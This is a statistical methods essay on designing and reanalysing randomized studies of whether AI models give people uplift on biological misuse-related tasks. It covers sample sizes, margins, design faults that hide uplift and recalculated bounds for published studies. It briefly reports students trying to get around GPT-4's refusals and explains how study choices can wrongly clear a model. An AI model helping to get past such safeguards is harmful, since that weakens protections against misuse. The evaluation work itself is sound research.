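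With 34 people per group and a 6.6% success rate, about two people in each group are expected to succeed. The Wald test's power, calculated by adding up the probabilities of every pair of success counts that would pass, is 77%. That is close to the planned power, but when successes are rare, the Wald test too often clears models whose uplift equals the margin, as in the earlier example with 40 people per group. A score-based test is safer, but its power to clear a model that gives no uplift is only 69% with 34 people per group. With 46 per group, its power is 82%. The study therefore realistically needs about 46 people per group for the 15-point margin and about 325 per group for the 5-point margin.

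At still lower baselines, the formula can give sample sizes too small for any result to exclude the margin. For a 1% baseline and a 5-point margin, it gives 49 per group. But if a model raised the success rate from zero to 5%, there would be an 8% chance that none of the 49 people using it succeeded, so even a result with no successes could not exclude that uplift at the 5% level. To exclude it, at least 59 people would have to try the task with the model and all fail.

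A team can avoid these problems by simulating the study. It draws random counts from the assumed success rates, applies the planned test, and repeats this thousands of times. *Sample Size Calculation in Dose Optimization Trials* recommends checking, by simulation or exact probabilities, how often the test passes when the two doses are equally good and how often it fails when the lower dose is unacceptably worse. The paper gives 80% as an example threshold for both. For misuse, the second rate should be at least 95%. *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (2022) similarly calculates the exact rates of false claims for several approximate tests at sample sizes chosen for 80% and 90% power.

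The simulation also shows whether the software can handle extreme results. Anderson (2022), in *Farrington-Manning in the Extreme Case*, reports that a common score-based test breaks down in two statistical packages when both observed proportions are 100%. A team would run into this problem if it counted failures instead of successes and every participant in both groups failed.

### A slightly helpful model is hard to clear

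The formula divides by the squared distance between the true uplift and the margin. If the true uplift is half the margin rather than zero, that distance halves and the study needs roughly four times as many participants. The increase is larger when uplift is measured as a percentage-point difference in success rates, because rates further from zero also vary more. Even a small departure from zero adds many participants. In Flight and Julious's table, a trial that needs 338 patients per group if the drugs are equal needs 599 if the new drug is worse by a quarter of the margin.

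Suppose a team recruits 305 people per group for the 5-point margin, and the model actually raises the success rate from 6.6% to 9.1%. This uplift is not meaningful by the panel's standard, but the study would have only a 31% chance of clearing the model. A developer whose internal tests suggest that a model helps a little should choose a sample size that assumes that amount of help, even though this may require more than a thousand people per group.

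Researchers will calculate a smaller sample size if they assume that the model makes people worse at the task. This is like assuming in a drug trial that the new drug is better than the old one. Schumi and Wittes calculate that a trial with a 50% success rate and a 5-point margin needs about 2,100 patients per group if the treatments are equal, but only about 1,000 if the new one is 2.5 points better. A developer could get a small sample size approved this way, but if the model in fact makes no difference, the study will probably be inconclusive.

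### The margin based on harm

The harm calculation in the section on margins gave a tolerable uplift of 0.25 percentage points. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, ruling out an uplift that large would take about 122,000 people per group, which no trial can recruit. Making the task harder doesn't solve this problem. Even if nobody could complete the task with the internet alone, about 1,200 people would have to attempt it with the model, and all of them would have to fail.

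The wider task margin of 5 points assumed that one in 20 people who pass the task could carry out the attack. With that margin, the required sample falls to about 305 participants per group. Whether the trial is feasible therefore depends on the one-in-20 assumption, which is the least certain number in the harm calculation.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, draw a more radical conclusion from a pilot at Los Alamos with five people per group. They think formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of how people use the model. Their rule of thumb is that the model group should be about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If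 that chance is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, there is only a 63% chance of seeing such an event even once. Observation may well be the best way to find out how a model helps, but it can't show that uplift is below a margin.

### Getting more precision from each person

The methods below also narrow the confidence interval, so the study can need far fewer participants, but each method requires an extra assumption or a more complicated study.

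Graded scores carry more information than pass-or-fail results, so a study that uses them can need fewer participants. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 6.6% of the internet-only group reach the pass mark. Raising every score by 0.31 standard deviations would then raise the success rate by 5 percentage points. A test of average scores with that margin needs 128 people per group, compared with 305 for a test of success rates. Hong and colleagues graded performance by dividing four laboratory tasks into 22 steps and analysing how far each person got. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing tasks into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before.

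The saving depends on the model helping everyone about equally. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the model raised the scores of one person in ten by 20 points, and all of them passed as a result, the average would rise by only 2 points, or 0.13 standard deviations. A large study of average scores would then find no meaningful uplift, even though the success rate had risen by 10 percentage points, twice the original margin.

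Researchers can also give each person several tasks and average the scores. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.4 between one person's scores on any two of them, the 0.2-standard-deviation study needs 161 people per group instead of 310. Each further task reduces that number by less, and the study would need at least 124 people per group however many tasks each person did. People also get tired, and an average over five tasks can hide large uplift on one of them.

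In a crossover design, each person does one task with the model and another without it, in random order. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. Julious's *Sample sizes for clinical trials with Normal data* covers the calculation for both crossover studies and studies with separate groups. With the same correlation of 0.4, a crossover study would need about 186 people in total, compared with 620 split between two separate groups.

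People who use the model first may remember what it taught them, and this carry-over can make uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose true uplift is 10 points, the margin is 8, and half the benefit persists into the next task. People who start with the internet alone improve by 10 points when they get the model, but people who start with the model lose only 5 when they give it up. The average difference is 7.5 points, so a large enough study would clear a model whose true uplift exceeds the margin. Waiting between tasks, as drug trials do to let a medicine leave the body, wouldn't solve this because participants can't unlearn a technique. A team could make everyone do the internet-only task first, but any benefit from practice would then count as uplift, though that error is at least on the cautious side.

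Adjusting for prior skill has fewer drawbacks. Everyone takes a test before random assignment, and the analysis removes the part of each final score that the test predicts. If the correlation between test and final scores is *r*, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.6 reduces it from 310 to 198, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. Good predictors may be scarce among novices. Of the characteristics that Hong and colleagues examined, only nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture in the internet group, and prior biology experience didn't. The team also has to choose the adjustment in advance.

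Interim analyses let a team stop early if the answer is already clear. If the team tests once halfway and once at the end, each test has to use a threshold of about 3% to keep the overall rate of false passes at 5%. This raises the maximum size from 310 to about 346 participants per group. A model that gives no uplift has roughly an even chance of passing at the halfway point, so the average size for such a model falls to about 260 per group. The team still has to budget for the maximum, and somebody independent should review the interim results so that the people running the study don't see them.

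Pooling several studies also narrows the interval, but it estimates only their average effect. If three models have true uplifts of 0, 0 and 12 points, their average of 4 is below a 5-point margin even though one model is far above it. Pooling is easier to defend when the studies test the same model against the same baseline. Even then, random-effects methods, which allow the true effect to differ between studies, can give small studies too much weight, as Schumi and Wittes warn. They cite an analysis of magnesium treatment in which one small trial dominated the estimate and led to a wrong conclusion.

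### Teams and repeated tasks are clusters

Five results from one person contain less information than one result from each of five people. The same applies to people who work in a team, because they share ideas and mistakes. Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster contributes *m* results and the correlation within a cluster is *r*, the number of results needed grows by

$$1 + (m - 1)\,r$$

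For teams of four with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so the study that needed 310 independent people per group needs 588, in 147 teams. If each team submits one joint plan, it provides only one result, and the study needs about 310 teams per group unless team scores vary less than individual scores.

Ignoring the clusters makes the confidence interval too narrow, which favours the developer. If an analyst treated the members of those teams as independent, a model exactly at the margin would pass about 12% of the time instead of 5%. If each person did five tasks, with a correlation of 0.4 between them, and the analyst treated the tasks as independent, the rate would be about 15%. Recruiting more people would not fix this, because the calculated standard error would be too small by the same proportion at any sample size.

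The team should also be the unit of random assignment. If one member has the model and another doesn't, the model's advice will reach both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to randomise at the level where participants can affect one another.

### When the baseline guess is wrong

The formulas for success rates need a baseline rate that nobody knows before the study. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% and observed 6.6%. The effect of such an error depends on the type of margin. The table shows the approximate power of two studies that both assumed a baseline rate of 6.6%, if the model gives no uplift.

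| True baseline | 5-point margin, 305 per group | Ratio margin of 2, 365 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 97% | 53% |
| 6.6% | 80% | 80% |
| 13.2% | 57% | 98% |

The difference between two success rates varies more as the rates approach 50%, so a higher baseline than expected reduces the power of a study whose margin is in percentage points. A study with a ratio margin loses power when the baseline is lower than expected, because the ratio becomes very unstable when there are few successes. For example, a team that had expected a success rate of 18.8% and chosen a ratio margin of 2 would have recruited 112 people per group, but at a true rate of 6.6% its power would have been about 40%.

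A low baseline raises power, but it can also make a margin in percentage points too lenient. In ISAR-SAFE, a heart trial that Quartagno and colleagues discuss, far fewer control patients than expected had the bad outcome. The trial easily met its margin in percentage points, but the data were also compatible with a threefold increase in risk, and the investigators didn't claim non-inferiority. In OVIVA, a trial of antibiotics for bone and joint infections, the investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of control patients and would accept 10% with the new treatment. The overall failure rate was higher than expected, at 12.5%, and they decided they could accept 20%, which widened the margin from 5 points to 7.5.

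Quartagno and colleagues propose that investigators choose in advance a curve giving the margin for every possible baseline rate. Their preferred curve lies between a fixed difference and a fixed ratio and keeps power roughly constant. In their simulations, adjusting a percentage-point margin this way raised the rate of false non-inferiority claims from the intended 2.5% to as much as 4–5%, so they suggest a stricter significance level. An uplift team could also use a curve, but its shape should depend on how much harm the panel will tolerate, because a curve chosen to preserve power would allow more uplift at higher baselines for the study's convenience.

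A small pilot won't give a precise estimate of the baseline either. If two of 30 people succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 22%, which includes the baseline in every row of the table. Quartagno and colleagues acknowledge that a team could re-estimate the sample size partway through, but say funders rarely accept large increases. A team can instead plan for a plausible range of baselines from the start. To keep 80% power at every baseline between 3.3% and 13.2%, a study needs about 567 people per group with the 5-point margin and about 755 with the ratio margin.

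## Design faults that make a model look harmless

The sample-size calculations assume that a study measures all the help the model gives. Many ordinary faults, like the failed randomisation described in the first section, make the two groups more alike than they should be. Such a fault makes it harder to show uplift in a superiority trial, but under the reversed null hypothesis it makes it easier to conclude that the model gives no meaningful uplift.

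In the planning task from the section on running the test, scores have a standard deviation of 15 and the margin is 8 points. If the model's true uplift is 12 points, the model should not pass the test. The table shows what happens if faults shrink the uplift that the study records.

| Uplift the study records, on average | Superiority test finds uplift, 60 per group | Reversed test clears the model, 60 per group | Reversed test clears the model, 400 per group |
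|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points (no faults) | 99% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 6 points | 58% | 18% | 59% |
| 4 points | 30% | 42% | 98% |

Recruiting more people for a study with faults like these makes false reassurance more likely. The 5% limit on wrongly clearing a model holds only if the study measures uplift without bias.

### Why the confidence bound gives no warning

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. An uplift study with assay sensitivity can detect uplift as large as the margin. A superiority trial without assay sensitivity fails to show that a drug works, but a drug that does nothing may pass a non-inferiority trial with the same fault. FDA raises the same concern about placebo-controlled trials meant to show that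 a drug does not worsen some safety measurement, which closely resemble uplift studies.

The upper confidence bound can't reveal this problem because it accounts only for chance variation in the scores. In the earlier example with 60 people per group, the averages were 41 and 39 and the upper bound was 6.5 points. The same scores, and therefore the same bound, could come from a model that gives little help or from a very helpful model that most participants never opened.

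A trial that finds a difference shows that it can detect one, but as FDA points out, a successful non-inferiority trial generally contains no such evidence. Some uplift studies provide partial evidence of this ability. The study with 400 people per group that put uplift between 1.3 and 4.7 points could evidently detect some uplift, but design faults might still have shrunk a true uplift of 12 points to a measured 3.

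Drug investigators can infer assay sensitivity from a record of similar trials that regularly detected the established drug's effect, provided they run the new trial well. Antidepressants work but lack such a record. Well-controlled trials don't regularly show them to be better than a placebo, so a trial in which two antidepressants look alike proves little. Uplift studies are too few and too different to provide such a record, so researchers have to look for faults in each study's own data.

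### Tasks that hide help

A very hard or very easy task can hide a model's uplift. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the model raises every score by half a standard deviation. If half the internet-only group would pass the task, the success rate rises by 19 percentage points. If only 1% would pass, it rises by 2.4 points, and if 99% would pass, by 0.8. With a 5-point margin, a large study would therefore find no meaningful uplift in the last two cases. Researchers should suspect this problem when nearly everyone in both groups fails or nearly everyone passes.

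Novices found the laboratory tasks in Hong and colleagues' study considerably harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. Participants had to pass a pipetting test before starting anything else. So many failed at first that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day, and after ten days they let everyone continue. Without those changes, people stuck at the pipetting test could not have shown any benefit from the model on later tasks.

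Scoring rules can create the same obstacle. In OpenAI's study, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that category. A real attempt would also fail without that step, but the rule hides any help the model gave with the later ones.

Short sessions understate uplift if participants need time to learn what the model is useful for. Zhang and colleagues collected participants' best answers at regular intervals. On most task sets, the model group's scores kept improving while the internet-only group's barely changed, so a shorter study would have recorded less uplift. Signs of this fault include many unfinished tasks and a gap between the groups that is still widening when time runs out. OpenAI limited its sessions to five hours for security reasons and acknowledged that an attacker would have longer. However, only two of its 100 participants failed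 to finish, and the median time was about three hours.

### Participants who get too little from the model

A study measures what its participants got from the model, which may be much less than the model could give. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to OpenAI's or Google's models, although a photograph of an experiment might help a model work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic's logs didn't include files, so some of these people may have shown images to Claude. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments).

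Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this. But the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could still have had a large benefit. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would make heavy use look less helpful than it was.

An inexpensive way to check whether participants are getting as much help from a model as they could is to give the model the same tasks without a person. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492 and the novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the models alone scored 0.605 and the novices with models scored 0.422. The novices could have done better by copying the models'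 answers, so the study understated what these models could add.

A model's score alone isn't an upper limit on what a person could achieve with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, novices with models scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. Comparing novices with the model alone is also no use for physical tasks. For those, a team could have a skilled user put the novices' questions to the same model again. If the skilled user gets correct answers where the novices got wrong ones, the novices' prompting was at fault.

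A study can understate a model's uplift if its participants have not yet learned to use AI well. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One expected little uplift for a complete newcomer to AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another wanted studies to separate how well people use AI now from how well they will use it a few years after a release. Training participants before the study reduces the problem. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training and concluded that effective use may require more.

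Limitations in the software around a model can also hide uplift. OpenAI switched off GPT-4's browsing and data-analysis tools for security reasons, and said the tools could have made the model considerably more useful. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues used an AI system that took video and voice input, and its unrefined interface made some of the pilot's problems worse. Even when everyone uses a model well, a few people can gain a lot while the average effect is small.

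Refusals are the easiest of these problems to find because they appear in the logs. OpenAI gave its students the standard GPT-4, which refused dangerous requests, and its experts a research version that did not. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A check using GPT-4 found a smaller gap, with refusals or technical errors in 28 student responses and 17 expert responses. The students also spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. Their smaller gain may therefore reflect refusals as well as lack of skill.

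Refusals can also increase during a study. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who had planned an experiment around a public model's behavior, then found the model refusing far more often. Researchers should pin the model version and plot refusals by date.

### Who actually used a model

If some of the comparison group use AI, or some of the model group ignore it, the groups become more alike. When everyone who uses the model gains about equally,

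$$\text{recorded uplift} = U \times (a - b)$$

where *a* is the share of the model group who used it and *b* is the share of the comparison group who used something equally good.

AI use in the control group can make the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Even if all four had received the full benefit, a true uplift of 12 points would still have appeared as 11.4, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The researchers had blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network and kept the groups in separate rooms. But the count of four depends on people admitting that they broke a rule, and the rule also covered AI use at home, where the blocks didn't apply.

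One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that cheating is a bigger risk here than in a drug trial, because patients in a comparison group usually can't obtain the drug. The interviewees suggested monitoring participants, scheduling the groups at different times, and offering an amnesty after the study so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Zhang and colleagues found that AI users wrote about 38 more words per answer and made more step-by-step lists, so the team should look more closely at any answers from the internet-only group that show the same pattern.

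Empty chat logs show which participants in the model group never used the model. In OpenAI's study, a small but noticeable share of that group never sent a message, and OpenAI said its results might therefore understate the model's strength. It also argued that optional use is realistic, since an attacker might wrongly dismiss AI as a tool. That is a fair point about average attackers today, but a claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift should also cover attackers who do use it.

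Several small faults can together hide a meaningful uplift. Suppose 20% of the model group ignore the model, 10% of the comparison group use AI, and everyone who uses it gets three-quarters of the benefit a practised user would. A true uplift of 12 points would then appear as 12 × 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 6.3 points. No single fault would bring it below the 8-point margin, but together they give a study with 400 people per group a 48% chance of wrongly concluding that the model gives no meaningful uplift.

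In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the virology design task was the only one of the eight task sets on which the model group did no better than the internet group. Participants already had the key paper, some models refused to help, and the researchers had accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. The scores can't show which of these problems mattered, or whether the models simply didn't help. A developer who had run only this task would have seen no uplift.

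### Dropouts, graders and effort

Twenty-five of the 153 people in the trial by Hong and colleagues left early or missed too many sessions, 12 from the internet group and 13 from the model group. The main analysis kept them in, mostly as failures; on the cell-growing task, only four of the 25 had succeeded. Counting dropouts as failures is cautious in a superiority trial, but in an equivalence or non-inferiority trial it favours the developer, because people counted as failures can't show uplift. If 16% of each group drop out and count as failures, a 12-point uplift becomes about 10.

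A more cautious method is to fill in the missing results as if the reversed null hypothesis were true. Analysts estimate what each dropout from the model group would have scored with the internet alone, then add the margin. If the model still passes, the missing results are unlikely to be the reason. The strictest version counts every dropout from the model group as a success and every dropout from the internet group as a failure. With 13 dropouts in a model group of 77, counting them as successes could by itself raise that group's success rate by 17 points, so few studies could pass unless dropouts were rare.

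Random grading errors shrink the measured difference between groups when graders mark answers pass or fail. If graders wrongly fail 20% of good answers and wrongly pass 20% of bad ones, a 12-percentage-point difference becomes 7.2. On a 100-point score, random errors instead widen the confidence interval, which makes the model harder to clear. But they also favour the developer if the team states its margin in standard deviations, because noise inflates the standard deviation and therefore the margin.

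Researchers can estimate the grading error rate by having two graders score the same answers without seeing each other's marks. OpenAI had a second expert confirm the first one's scores, which catches mistakes but reveals less about how often independent graders would disagree. Hiding from graders which participants had the model prevents favouritism, but a grader who gives everyone a middling score can still make the groups look alike. Hong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring results with instruments, such as an automated cell counter.

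Low motivation is hard to separate from low ability. Paskov and colleagues heard in interviews that people who stand in for attackers have different reasons to persist. Most participants in the written tasks run by Zhang and colleagues were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. The researchers considered this a protection against cheating, but it also gave participants less reason to work hard, and someone content with a passable answer may never ask the model a difficult question. Possible signs of low motivation include few messages, long idle periods and early finishes with incomplete answers. A bonus for good results would help, as long as the team also watches for the cheating it encourages.

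### Assigned groups and compliers

Researchers can analyse all participants by their randomly assigned group, or only those who followed the rules. Including everyone preserves the benefit of randomisation, but people who ignored the model and people who cheated both make uplift look smaller.

Excluding participants who were given the model but didn't use it can hide uplift, because those who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. Suppose half the participants would use the model if they had it, and they are the weaker half. Without it they would average 34 points and the others 44, so the internet-only group averages 39. If the model adds 12 points for everyone who uses it, the users average 46, and the comparison shows an uplift of 7 points instead of 12.

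- By assigned group, the averages are 45 and 39, a gap of 6 points.
- Among compliers, the model users average 46 and the internet-only group 39, a gap of 7 points.

Both gaps are below the 8-point margin, although using the model raises a participant's score by 12 points. If the stronger half had used the model instead, the complier gap would have been 17 points and the assigned-group gap would still have been 6.

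A claim of no meaningful uplift should therefore pass both analyses. If they disagree, compliance affected the result, and the team shouldn't clear the model until it understands how. Even if they agree, the answer can still be wrong, as the example shows.

Analysts can also estimate the effect on people who use the model without giving up randomisation, by dividing the assigned-group gap by *a* − *b*, the difference between the groups in the share who used AI. In the example this gives 6 / 0.5 = 12 points, the correct answer. The method works if assignment to the model group affects scores only through use of the model. Dividing also raises the upper bound. With 400 people per group, it goes from about 7.7 points, which passes, to 15.5, which clearly fails.

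The choice of analysis affected the result in the trial by Hong and colleagues. On the cell-growing task, the success rates by assigned group were 68.8% with the models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among people who followed the protocol, they were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), so the gap grew from about 14 points to 17. A committee that didn't know who was in which group decided who had followed the protocol, which prevented anyone from selecting people to get a preferred result. But the committee's definition mostly concerned attendance, and a single recorded interaction with the assigned tools met its requirement on use. The second analysis therefore removed people who were absent but kept those who attended and hardly used the models.

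### Adding a group that should improve

Each of these checks is for a particular fault, but a positive control tests the whole experiment by giving an extra group help that researchers already know to be effective. Drug investigators do this when they test whether a new medicine lengthens the QT interval, the heart measurement with the 10-millisecond limit. One group takes a drug known to lengthen it. If that group's readings don't change, the trial has missed a known effect, so flat readings from the new medicine aren't evidence that it has no effect.

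In an uplift study, one group would have the internet, a second would also have the model, and a third would have the internet and a human tutor or a stronger AI model. If the third group does no better than the first, the study can't show that the model gives no meaningful uplift, however low the upper bound on the estimated effect. A finding of meaningful uplift could still be valid, because the study would have detected a difference. Hong and colleagues, OpenAI, and Zhang and colleagues all ran their studies without a group like the third.

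The type of help determines which faults the control can catch. People given a tutor should fail to improve if the task is impossible, the sessions are too short or the participants aren't trying. But a tutor doesn't refuse and needs no skilful prompting, so the tutored group could do well even if the participants given the model had no idea how to use it. A stronger model also tests elicitation, provided that people use it through the same software and with the same training. There has to be independent evidence that the stronger model helps with this kind of task. A team that is unsure which faults to expect could include both groups.

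The size of the known effect also matters, because an experiment that can detect a large gain may still miss a small one. In the earlier invented table, a tutor raised novices' success rate from 10% to 35%. A study with that 10% baseline and a 5-point margin needs about 445 people in each of its two main groups. Adding about 25 tutored people would give it an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point gain. Help known to add only 5 points, the size of the margin, would be a much better test, but the group receiving it would need about 630 people.

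A team can use even a small tutored control group to estimate how much the study understates effects, by comparing the group's gain with the expected one. Suppose tutoring reliably adds 25 points in other studies but only 10 in this one, which is 40% of the expected effect. If the model's effect shrank in the same proportion, an upper bound of 4 points would correspond to a true bound of 10, twice the 5-point margin. This correction is rough, because a control group of 25 people gives an imprecise estimate and some faults affect the model and the tutor differently, but it is still a good reason not to clear the model.

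An extra group need not add much to the cost of a large trial. In his article for METR, Righetti puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, most of it fixed, and describes adding another AI model as straightforward once a team has recruited participants. A tutored group would cost more than another AI group because tutors have to attend the sessions. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, so five tutors with five pupils each would work 780 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $78,000, or about 4% of the original budget. Participants who share a tutor also form a cluster, so the team would need more participants than if their results were independent.

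The ethical problem is harder, because a positive control deliberately makes people better at a task that resembles part of a real misuse. OpenAI limited its sample partly because every study of this kind exposes more people to dangerous information. It also vetted participants and based each task on a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. A team can reduce the risk further by choosing a harmless task that needs similar skills, as Hong and colleagues did with harmless biological materials. A tutor can then teach the task properly without giving anyone instructions for causing harm. However, a harmless task is less like the misuse it represents, and the positive control can't show whether the results carry over to that misuse.

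## What published uplift studies would show with the hypothesis reversed

Readers can reanalyze a published superiority test with the hypothesis reversed if the paper reports enough numbers. To calculate an upper confidence bound on the uplift, they need only the observed uplift, the number of people in each group and, for scores, the standard deviation. This calculation doesn't correct for the faults described in the previous section, so if those faults reduced the uplift a study recorded, the true bound is higher.

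The figures described below as recalculated are derived from the studies' published counts and averages but do not appear in the studies. Each is a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is slightly lower than the upper end of a published two-sided 95% interval, a 97.5% bound. Without an agreed margin to test against, the most useful result is the smallest margin each study could have met.

### How much a small study can exclude

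In RAND's 2024 red-team study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. Gupta and colleagues report that the study had 15 teams, used models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). According to OpenAI, the RAND researchers concluded that language models did not increase access to information at the time.

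The p-value and the number of teams are enough for a rough bound. Suppose a two-sided test compared all 15 teams, seven in one group and eight in the other. A p-value of 0.64 then means the observed difference was about 0.48 standard errors. The recalculated upper bound is 1.2 standard deviations if the teams with the chatbot did better and 0.7 if they did worse. The bound would be higher if the test compared fewer teams, which is possible because the 15 included several types of team.

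One standard deviation is a large uplift. In the earlier bell-curve example, it raised the share of novices who were dangerous from 1% to about 9%. RAND's data can rule out an uplift that large only if the teams with the chatbot did worse than the teams without it.

The next table shows how much uplift would remain possible if a study's two groups had exactly the same average score. All the bounds are recalculated, assuming participants were split as evenly as possible where group sizes are unknown.

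| People or teams per group | Upper bound if the groups tie, in standard deviations | Study of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.37 | Anthropic's laboratory trial with 8 people |
| 5 | 1.18 | The Los Alamos pilot |
| 7 and 8 | 0.92 | RAND |
| 10 | 0.78 | Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups |
| 25 | 0.47 | OpenAI, each cohort |
| 49 and 90 | 0.29 | Gupta and colleagues, biology |

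Gupta and colleagues summarise both of the Anthropic trials in this table as finding no uplift or no significant uplift. The groups were so small that even if both had achieved the same score, a large uplift would still have been possible. In publicly funded British non-inferiority trials, the median margin for scores is 0.35 standard deviations. Only the Amazon-led study could have ruled out an uplift that large if its groups had scored the same.

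In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than experts without it. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each combination of metric, task and cohort, and found nothing significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, but added that the result is not conclusive.

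A claim that uplift is "at most" some amount needs an upper bound. With 25 people per group, the bound is the observed uplift plus 0.47 times the standard deviation of people's scores. OpenAI's written results omit the standard deviations, but an analyst could calculate them from the raw data the company released. One of OpenAI's footnotes also narrows the range, because it reports that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. If the footnote refers to the experts, whose gain was larger, and to a 5% threshold, the lower end of the 90% interval must be above zero and, because the interval is symmetrical around 0.88, the upper end must be below 1.76.

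The recalculated upper bound for experts is therefore between 0.88 and 1.76 points. If "mild" covers a gain of 1.76 points on a ten-point scale, the data support OpenAI's summary. They would not support it at the Amazon-led team's margin of 10% of the range, or 0.9 points, because the observed gain is almost that large. The students' result could have met this margin if their scores had a standard deviation below about 1.4.

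The Bonferroni correction also made uplift harder to find. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 combinations, and correcting for all of them would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people per group, an uplift of one standard deviation would then be significant in a single comparison about 60% of the time, compared with 97% without the correction. The correction is reasonable for researchers who want to avoid false alarms, but a developer who claims that uplift is below the margin on every outcome doesn't need one, for the reason given in the section on running the test.

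OpenAI also compared how many people scored at least 8 out of 10. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was significant in exact tests. Counts from groups this small can rule out only large increases. If five of 25 people in each group had reached 8, the upper bound on the difference would still be about 19 percentage points.

### A trial that excludes a 15-point gain but not a doubling

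Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial whose main outcome was the share of novices who completed three core laboratory tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 novices with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. The one-sided exact test gave p = 0.759.

The researchers had expected a very different result. They planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without, which required about 75 people per group. Subject experts and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 27% and 12%, a gain of 15 percentage points.

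With Newcombe's method, the recalculated upper bound is 5.4 percentage points, so the trial excludes both the gain the researchers planned for and the gain the forecasters expected. The risk ratio is much less certain. Its reported 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and its recalculated 95% upper bound is 2.2.

This table gives recalculated p-values for several margins, using a score-based test.

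| Margin | p-value of the reversed test | Excluded at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.059 | No |
| 10 points | 0.006 | Yes |
| 15 points (the forecast gain) | under 0.001 | Yes |
| A doubling | 0.069 | No |
| 2.15-fold (the planned rates as a ratio) | 0.054 | No |
| A tripling | 0.014 | Yes |

The planned effect is far outside what the data allow when expressed as a difference of 21.6 points, but the data can't quite exclude it when it is expressed as a ratio of 2.15. This is because the baseline success rate turned out to be low and is itself uncertain. If the models raised success 2.2-fold, the rates that fit the data best are 3.6% and 8.0%, only 4.4 points apart. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on whether a difference or a ratio is the more suitable margin for real attacks.

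With only nine successes, the verdict at a 5-point margin is fragile. The models would pass under the crude Wald method, which gives an upper bound of 4.9 points, but not under Newcombe's method or the score-based test. Newcombe's bound is 5.4 points, and one more success in the model group would have raised it to 7.0. Restricting the analysis to people who followed the protocol, which a reversed test also requires, gives a Newcombe bound of 6.4.

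The individual tasks give a less reassuring picture. Some of the success rates below follow from the differences and ratios that the paper reports.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Upper bound in points (recalculated) | Upper end of the reported 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 5 | 2.62 |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 15 | 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 26 | 1.62 |
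| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | 7 | 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 16 | 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 12 | 4.43 |

A claim that uplift was below 15 points on every task would fail for cell culture and virus production. Cell culture has by far the highest upper bound in points, and RNA measurement has the highest as a ratio. The core sequence has a small upper bound in points because its rates are low.

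The planning figures for the separate tasks were poor predictions of where the models would help. In their simulations, Hong and colleagues assumed a gain of only 5 points for cell culture, but the observed gain was 13.6. They assumed a gain of 27 points for DNA assembly, but the upper bound from the trial was only about 7. In the chat logs, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for that task, which may be why they didn't help more. Neither task showed a significant gain, but a reversed test uses the upper bounds to distinguish DNA assembly, where the models probably didn't help much, from cell culture, where they may have helped a great deal.

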